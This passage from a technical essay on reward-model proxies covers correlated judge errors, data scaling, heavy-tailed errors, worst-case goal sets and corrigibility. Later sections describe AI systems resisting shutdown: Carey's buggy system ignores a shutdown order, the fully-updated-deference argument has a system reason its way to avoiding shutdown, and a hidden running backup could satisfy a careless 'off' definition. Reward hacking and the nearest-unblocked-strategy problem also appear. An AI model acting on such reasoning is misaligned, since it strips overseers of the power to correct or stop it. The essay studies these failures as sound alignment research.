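Some of this correlation may come from the labels. When most annotators are mistaken, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the labeling error looks like an error the models share. But the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance, the effective number was 1.99.

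Bad labels explain some cases of near-unanimous agreement among models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of them, every model's answer was marked wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But the key was right on most of the 160 questions.

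Kohli's panel was small, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, where every question had three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks. On the other, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But an optimizer can use an error that most models are prone to against a whole panel.

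Companies and architectures explain only a small part of the agreement. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Pairs of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

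Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected if they were independent and had the same accuracies, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

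They then tested whether a judge model's similarity to another model affects the marks it gives. Nine judges marked free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

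If models' errors keep becoming more alike as the models improve, ρ will rise with each generation and the ceiling of 1/ρ will fall. Better models also make fewer errors, which lowers σ², so an ensemble of newer models may still beat an ensemble of older ones. But combining the newer models will add less to what the best one achieves alone.

### People make the same mistakes too

Programs written by people working separately also fail together, so shared training data cannot be the whole explanation. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method assumes that the programs fail independently.

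*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

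Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, eight or more programs would have failed together only about twice in 10 billion tests, even if every program had failed on 1 percent of inputs. In a conclusion quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

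Their explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone go wrong in the same places. The students named similar parts as the most difficult in a questionnaire, which supports this. A panel of proxies can fail together for the same reason. It is harder to judge whether an essay's argument holds up than whether the essay is long and well organized, so separately trained judges may all give too much credit for length and organization.

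The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers were students with only a few months of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The certificate for reward models had a milder form of this problem, because it needed about 100,000 pairs of answers and had 80.

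Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made it easy to write many versions. The correlations among models are a reason to expect those versions to share bugs too.

### When more judges help, and which differences matter

The mathematical case for ensembles is strong when the proxies' errors center on the truth, because averaging reduces the errors before optimization magnifies them exponentially. Under a KL penalty of weight c, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by e^(1/c), which is 2.7 when c is 1 and 55 when c is 0.25.

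*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves how quickly averaging more reward models helps. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from a distribution whose average score for every answer equals the true reward. As n grows, a language model optimized on their mean approaches the true score it would have reached if optimized on the true reward with the same penalty. The bound on the expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it.

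Reward models that differ only in their random seeds are independent draws in this sense, but averaging them doesn't remove any bias from their shared labels or pretrained model, however large n gets. The theorem is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 1/ρ. It covers errors that vary from one reward model to the next, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

Of the ways to lower the correlation between proxies' errors, varying pretraining has the most direct evidence, which comes from the comparison of seeds in *Helping or Herding?*. Varying only fine-tuning doesn't remove the blind spots that proxies share from pretraining.

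Choosing judges from different model families makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to err on the same hard items.

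Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number near 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the effective number to 1.94. Adding less accurate models may lower the correlation, but the errors would be larger.

A different kind of measurement, such as a program that compares a final number with the correct one, is more promising because it does not reward lists or length. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining such an exact check with a separate judge when looking for shared errors. People may also make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it leaves out any bias that one person carries across items. We don't yet know whether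 panels that mix people and models would do as well.

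## How much more measurement does stronger optimization need?

An ensemble gets more out of the preference data that a developer already has. The other way to improve a proxy is to collect more data, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how quickly the need for it grows. With M comparisons and K nats of KL divergence, the largest possible gain in the true goal is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)).

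The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, give or take a constant, more optimization brings no gain until the developer collects more comparisons.

### Where the law comes from

The model has a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. The developer picks M pairs of answers, without knowing their rewards or which question will come up, and learns which answer in each pair is better. The starting system ignores reward when it picks among the relevant answers, so it earns the average reward. The gain is how much more the optimized system earns.

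One limit on the gain comes from the divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f under the optimized system is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting system. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the average. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right side smallest gives

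gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and a question makes about 2pM of them relevant. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. At best, the system finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This ceiling applies even when the data is used perfectly. If a proxy scored each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, the true reward would level off under strong optimization and never decline. The declines in the gold-model experiments are a further loss beyond what the ceiling imposes.

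Aouad and colleagues also give a method whose gain grows at the same rate. They pick √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which takes about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large budgets, the gain is close to σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Noisy labels slow the gain's growth but don't change the form of this expression.

### Squaring the data, or matching the candidates

The usable nats grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them requires squaring the data. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million, and the next doubling would take a trillion. Each doubling of the nats multiplies the gain by only about 1.4.

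The same law is much less discouraging for best-of-n, because n draws use only about log n − 1 nats. If log(2pM) nats are usable, the largest usable n is about 5.4pM, so ten times as many candidates require ten times as many comparisons.

That is the optimistic end of the range. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 13.3 nats, or about 1.6 million candidates. Comparing every pair among 775 answers takes the same number of comparisons but supports only 6.7 nats, or about 2,100 candidates. With that method, supporting ten times as many candidates takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues don't determine where the best method falls between these two.

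### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of answers per question. They increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding questions. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, or 8 nats, on 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

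With clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. When random noise in the preferences changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent. Lines in M or √M fit far worse, which is good evidence for steeply diminishing returns.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2 percent. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when labels were clean. The difference matters for extrapolation, because squaring the amount of data doubles log M but raises its square root by only 41 percent. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the number of draws at which it occurred, so the claim about how many candidates a developer can usefully search rests mainly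 on the theory.

The experiment also conflicts with the theory's assumption that the developer learns nothing about answers it hasn't compared. None of the 128 test questions appeared in the training data, so the developer had compared none of the candidate answers. If the assumption were true, the gain would have been zero. It was positive and grew with the amount of training data, so the proxies had learned something general about good answers.

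Aouad and colleagues use p loosely to represent this generalization. If each comparison gave information about ten times as many questions, p would be ten times larger, and the usable nats would increase one time by log 10, or about 2.3. The benefit is limited because p can't exceed 1.

The law would not apply to a proxy that generalized well enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper on failure modes, includes a short proof. Suppose the proxy's score is within ε of the true value for every option. The best option then scores at most ε below its true value. The option the optimizer picks scores at least as high, and its true value is at most ε below its score. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, however many options there are and however hard the search. But the proxy must be within ε for every option, including the strange ones that only strong optimization finds, and accuracy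 on ordinary answers can't establish that.

### When rare errors are enormous

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, and true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. These errors have a variance of 0.75. Compare them with normal errors of variance 1, and let both kinds be independent of quality. On ordinary answers the heavy-tailed proxy looks slightly better, since its correlation with true quality is 0.76 against 0.71. Under best-of-n it is far worse:

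| Draws | Heavy-tailed error that one answer in n exceeds | Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.004 | 4.3 |

With heavy tails, the winner is simply the most overrated answer, and its quality is close to average. The proxy score keeps climbing anyway.

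*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can safely be when errors have tails like these. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 percent can backfire. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal, by the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the proxy informative down to about the best one in 50 billion.

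They also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available algorithm for the goal scored 56,539.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not help, even though it penalizes a system for making rare answers more common. In the example above, one answer in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. A system that raised this chance to one in 100,000, and otherwise stayed the same, would add about 15 points to its average score without improving true quality. The KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. By moving further into the tail, the system can make the score arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small,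 so no fixed penalty weight prevents this.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Best-of-n is also less prone to runaway scores. For a class of tails lighter than the one in the example, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the score grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound doesn't ensure that the selected answers are good.

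Capping the proxy's scores rules out the unlimited version of this failure, but it can introduce a new error when the true goal itself has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if the developer capped its reward.

### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked normally distributed for the smaller reward model, but the shape of the distribution was ambiguous for the larger one.

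Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the study also used an attack algorithm to search for strings that the larger reward model overrated. The highest-scoring string was only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. The chat model was so unlikely to produce this string that raising its frequency to 1 percent would require over 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and add about 0.02 points to the average score.

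*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and prompts, with upper tails close to those of a normal distribution. This is reassuring about ordinary sampling, but a sample of 16,000 cannot show what happens once in a billion answers. The scores combine quality and error, so light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The scores are also for text, and the stock-trading example suggests that rewards based on events in the world may behave differently.

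Light-tailed errors, such as the normal noise discussed earlier, don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if any such errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, performance on the true goal can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They think the gold-model experiments probably found declines because the errors depend on quality.

A little dependence between error and quality is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose answers within one point of average quality have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The highest scores then go to overrated middling answers, and the average quality of the selected answers tends to zero as selection gets stricter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) finds the same effect for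 right and wrong answers. Even when scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can get the highest score under heavy sampling if their scores are lower on average but vary more than those of right answers.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for normally distributed quality and error. If quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, each extra point of proxy score changes quality by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points on average. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, quality falls by a quarter of a point. Quality falls as the proxy score rises only if errors vary more than quality and tend to be larger for worse answers.

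The outcome is even worse when errors have heavy tails and also depend on the quality of the answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have thicker tails for worse answers. Strict enough selection then makes the true goal fall without limit.

### Catastrophe in large outcome spaces

In all these models, the optimizer picks from a fixed distribution of answers. An agent that acts in the world can also cause outcomes that nobody has sampled. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it.

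They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or the goal, such as a robot with untrained controls that falls over. The lower baseline is the value a capable agent achieves by maximizing an objective unrelated to the true goal. They expect this value to be much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to serve the unrelated objective.

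In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is safe with probability q, independently of every other outcome. Each is also attainable with probability r, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones are. The proxy must therefore rank safe outcomes highly enough that the best attainable one is likely to be safe. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability at least s, where s is greater than q, the proxy must contain at least

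(1/r) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true goal. The factor 1/r is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list before one of them proves attainable.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants a safe outcome half the time. The bracketed term is then about 9 bits, and the total is about 9 billion bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons, 30,000 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

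Marklund and colleagues estimate much larger numbers for an agent that maintains software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out any safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes only about 20 bits. Their estimate therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Language models also train on far more than a few billion bits of text, some of which is about what people value.

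The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues contradicts a similar assumption. Marklund and colleagues relax the theorem's assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so the requirement depends on whether the agent can attain any outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But if attainability varies within groups, large groups would usually contain an attainable outcome, and the requirement could shrink a great deal.

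The result also gives no probability of catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophe is possible in its own model, but notes that a probability would require assumptions about which wrong objectives a system is likely to have.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is an almost perfect optimizer and that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that a less capable agent can do better than the upper baseline with a proxy that contains very little information. They also suggest that updating the objective as the agent acts might prevent catastrophe, but leave open when it would.

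### What it costs to keep up

A proxy permanently removes the decline if its errors are small for every option, or if they are light-tailed and independent of quality. The gold-model declines are evidence that learned reward models do not usually meet either condition.

Where collecting more data delays the decline, the amount needed depends on the optimizer. For best-of-n, the data must grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates and at most with its square. That may be practical, since one dataset serves every question. Keeping up with reinforcement learning is harder, because doubling the training roughly quadrupled the nats in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs. By the scaling law, making all those nats useful would require raising the amount of data to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The real need may be smaller, because reinforcement learning gets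 less reward from each nat than best-of-n does.

With heavy-tailed errors, a better measure tends to delay large errors by only a fixed amount of optimization. If every error in the numerical example were half as large, best-of-n could search eight times as many candidates before encountering an error of a given size, but that is only 2.1 more nats. With normal errors, the same improvement would quadruple the usable nats. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving heavy-tailed errors might not help at all, because the loophole that Kwa and colleagues describe requires almost no KL divergence at either error size.

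## What if the true goal is not among the candidates?

Better data improves a proxy, but a stronger optimizer requires more of it. Worst-case choice offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the strength of optimization. The designer lists a set of candidate goals, called a proxy set, and scores each option by its lowest value under any of them. The minimum rule for reward-model ensembles is a small version of this.

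Call option a's score W(a), and let V be the true goal. If V is in the set, V(a) is one of the numbers that the minimum covers, so

V(a) ≥ W(a) for every option a.

The optimizer picks the option with the highest W, which is a lower bound on that option's true value. Searching more options can only raise this bound. The chosen option's true value can still fall as the search widens, but not below the bound.

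The proof uses V's membership in the set only to conclude that V(a) is one of the candidates' values for option a. A slightly weaker assumption would be enough. A weighted average of the candidates is never below their minimum, so the floor also holds if V is at least as high as some fixed weighted average of them for every option. If V is never more than ε below that average, the floor drops by ε.

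### A factory with three features

Suppose a factory's plans have three features: output, wages and toxic waste. A goal assigns a weight to each feature, and a plan's value is the weighted sum. The true goal has weights (1, 1, −5). The designer is unsure whether output or wages matters more, so the set of candidate goals contains (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Both give waste a weight of 0 because nobody thought of it.

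| Goal | Plan A (1, 1, 0) | Plan B (1.2, 1.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 3.6 |
| Candidate (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 3.6 |
| Worst case over the two candidates | 3 | 3.6 |
| True goal (1, 1, −5) | 2 | −2.6 |
| Worst case with the true goal added | 2 | −2.6 |

Worst-case choice picks plan B, which scores at least 3.6 under every candidate goal, although its true value is −2.6. Adding the true goal to the set reverses the choice. More uncertainty about how much output and wages matter would not have helped, because B has more of both and so scores higher under every candidate goal that gives them positive weight and ignores waste.

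Someone has to suspect that waste is bad, but the designer doesn't need to know its exact weight. A candidate with weights (1, 1, −0.5) gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 1.9, which is enough to reverse the choice.

A designer who doesn't know what is missing could allow every weight vector up to some maximum length L, which makes the set wide enough to contain the true goal. A plan's worst-case score is then −L times the length of its feature vector, which gives −1.41L for A and −1.97L for B. Doing nothing, at (0, 0, 0), scores 0 and always wins, so the set is useless for choosing a plan.

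Even the claim that doing nothing is safe is an assumption. Doing nothing scores 0 because the features measure changes from the present, but inaction can itself change things, as when a driver lets go of the wheel on a highway. The designer needs a baseline that people trust. If the factory has run safely on plan A for years, the designer can score every plan by its difference from A. Using the any-weights set then results in plan A, which has a true value of 2 instead of 0. To do better than A, the designer has to rule out some goals.

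There is a case for ruling out many candidate goals. The catastrophic proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* exist for any misspecification, however small, but the paper describes the one in its proof as not particularly natural. Including every such proxy among the candidates means giving up good plans to guard against goals that nobody holds. The paper also hints that the most useful thing to know is the value of the single worst outcome, if there is one. If every proxy has to value that outcome correctly, none of them is totally catastrophic, however wrong they are about everything else.

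### When every candidate leaves out the same thing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the general problem that the factory's waste illustrates. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, a robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them, and a resource limit forces trade-offs among them.

Their example is a system that ranks online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources toward them, it may pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is 14.1 and the users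 are worse off than at the start. The true value rises and then falls even though the proxy has no noise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. They also prove that the damage is unlimited exactly when the omitted attribute can fall without limit and gains elsewhere eventually fail to make up for the loss. If two attributes count equally and can always be traded one for one, raising one at the other's expense may do no overall harm.

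Choosing the option with the best worst-case score across a finite set of candidate goals does not avoid this problem. If every candidate is an increasing function of the same attributes, so is their minimum, and the theorem applies to it as it does to any single proxy.

People in the model can do better with a reward that refers to the whole state of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take this as support for penalizing an AI system's impact on its surroundings. Designers can use such a penalty without knowing which attributes matter, but they need a description of the world in which a change in the omitted attribute shows up.

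### Uncertainty that shrinks around a wrong answer

A designer can let the system learn from people's choices which candidate goals to keep, instead of fixing the set in advance. This makes things worse if the true goal was never among the candidates.

In the factory example, managers might repeatedly choose between a process with features (1, 0, 0.2) and one with features (0, 1, 0). Under the true goal the processes are worth 0 and 1, and the managers pick the second because it makes no waste. A learner whose candidates leave out waste infers that the managers care about wages. If it assumes that people pick the better option 90 percent of the time, each choice multiplies the odds in favor of (1, 2, 0) by 9. After five choices the odds are 59,049 to 1. The learner now assigns almost all its probability to the wrong weights, and it still prefers plan B.

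A well-known proposal for keeping AI systems under control relies on this kind of uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot allows for error in its estimate of what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to a person. On average, acting at once is worth 1, switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 2, because the person allows the action only if it is good. The robot therefore has a reason to let people keep control of its off switch.

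A robot's reason to defer to a human disappears if the true goal is not among the candidates it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small game in which an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system compute those values as 2 and 54. Both are above 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human says, then ignores an order to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the overall average is negative whatever policy the human follows.

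The system has the correct probabilities for the quantity it knows to be uncertain, but it assigns zero probability to a sign error. Carey points out that its beliefs therefore never converge on the truth. The theorems behind the off-switch proposal assume that the system's beliefs are correct.

Forcing the system to obey the switch restores an average gain of 0.9, until a faulty system finds a way around the switch. Rewarding shutdown makes even a working system turn itself off. A subtler patch gives the system a shutdown reward exactly equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This works if going around the switch slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that safety doesn't depend on a perfect list of candidate goals.

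*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to guarantee that a system obeys shutdown orders in a one-round version of the off-switch game, using a small set of separate utility functions. It counts the switch as working if the system enters an "off" state when it has waited for an order and is told to stop. Someone still has to define the "off" states correctly, since a system that leaves a hidden backup running elsewhere might satisfy a careless definition.

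Learning can undermine deference even without a bug. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* imagines a system with three candidate goals. While it pursues the first, its programmers walk toward the off switch, so it concludes that the right goal is the second or the third. Suppose the best compromise between those two scores 3 on either, while people, who know the right goal, would score 6 without the system. Shutting down then looks better than pursuing the compromise. But the system could score 10 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows the right goal, and then pursuing that goal itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

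*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, which made it in reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument's force depends on whether the true goal is among the candidates the system starts with. According to Arbital, if designers could write down a starting set from which learning reliably led to the true goal, they could just let the system learn. The danger is that the system finishes learning with a wrong goal and then has no reason to listen to people.

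One weakness of the argument is that, after a shutdown, people could restart a corrected version that is just as capable, which would make shutting down worth nearly 10 as well. That helps if the correction selects one of the three candidates. But if people want to install a different goal, the corrected version may score badly under all of the old version's three candidates.

Making the system believe it can't learn the goal by watching people doesn't help. The system defers to people only if it believes they act on the right goal, and if they do, their behavior reveals that goal.

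### Blocking bad plans one at a time

If designers add a missing goal only after a bad plan appears, the optimizer can still find another bad plan. In the factory example, adding (1, 1, −5) blocks plan B. But suppose the optimizer then finds plan C, which has the same output and wages as B but ships the waste abroad, where no feature in the model records it. C scores 3.6, 3.6 and 2.4 under the three candidate goals, so its worst case is 2.4. Plan A's worst case is 2, so the optimizer picks C.

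Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this will keep happening. In its example, programmers build a system to make people happy and then find that it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and the system turns to cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. Further patches lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug. After each fix, the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find the next option.

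The argument holds only if the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the space of options is too complicated to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square works because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. People obeying the letter of a law often switch to something just outside what it bans, as the argument predicts.

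*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether a system could learn from example patches to infer the ones people haven't written yet, such as "Don't imprison small children." A comment on the post describes a real case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed strategies for a naval wargame, and several times, when the rules changed to block one strategy, it found a similar one.

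A commenter on Arbital's article agrees that a system with ad hoc penalties is doomed but doubts that reasonable people would build one. The commenter thinks that if nobody can explicitly define what they want to maximize, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. The disagreement is then about whether such a system would also search a rich space for the highest score. Arbital's more modest practical advice is to permit a limited range of known strategies instead of forbidding a growing list of bad ones.

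### Sets bounded by correlation

A designer can also define the set by a property instead of listing goals. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a baseline policy, which is some existing way of behaving. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the baseline produces. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the baseline gets.

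This definition doesn't refer to features, so it can cover a true goal that depends on things nobody listed. It limits how much those things can matter in ordinary behavior, but the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations the baseline never reaches.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the worst case over every reward with correlation r to the proxy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the baseline, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new policy has moved. To compute it, divide how often the new policy reaches each situation and action by how often the baseline does, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the baseline's behavior. If the true reward is in the set, then

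true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

with the true gain also in standard deviations. The formula has a simple origin. Under the baseline, the true reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest in just those places that the new policy visits more often.

For best-of-n, the formula shows how much optimization such a guarantee can survive. If the baseline's proxy scores are normally distributed, g is the average of the highest of n normal draws and χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The floors come out as follows:

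| Correlation r | Draws with the highest floor | Floor at that point, in standard deviations | Most draws with a floor above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.39 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.80 | about 57 |

A floor above zero at 1,000 draws requires a correlation of about 0.99. Results would usually be better than the floor, because the true reward is unlikely to be the worst member of the set. But the guarantee covers only mild optimization, because this set is wide enough to penalize every departure from the baseline. The original worst-case floor, by contrast, rises with more search.

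Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The usual KL penalty covers only the choice of action at each step, but one unusual action can lead to situations the baseline never reaches. The χ² penalty covers those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on situations gave better true reward than penalties on actions in four realistic settings.

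Liu and colleagues compared their method with that one across five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a simulated tomato-watering task and language-model training. The pandemic test resembles the factory because the true reward includes a political cost that the proxy leaves out. The new method achieved the highest worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language-model test, a reward-model ensemble improved only slightly on the baseline's true reward, and its worst-case reward was lower than the new method's.

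They also tried a narrower set, which assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. It gave the best worst-case results when the evaluation used the same features as training. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training, its performance declined, while the broader set's performance barely changed.

The worst-case scores exclude runs in which the trained policy still visited situations that the baseline never reached, because the worst case there has no limit. Liu and colleagues reported separately how often such visits occurred. They found none in the pandemic and glucose tests, but say that the network that estimates visits may have missed rare events.

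The method also needs a value for r, the correlation, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the true goal is again outside the set of candidates.

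### Deferring to a mentor

Even with a well-chosen set of candidates, every new plan may look risky. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a system that can then hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

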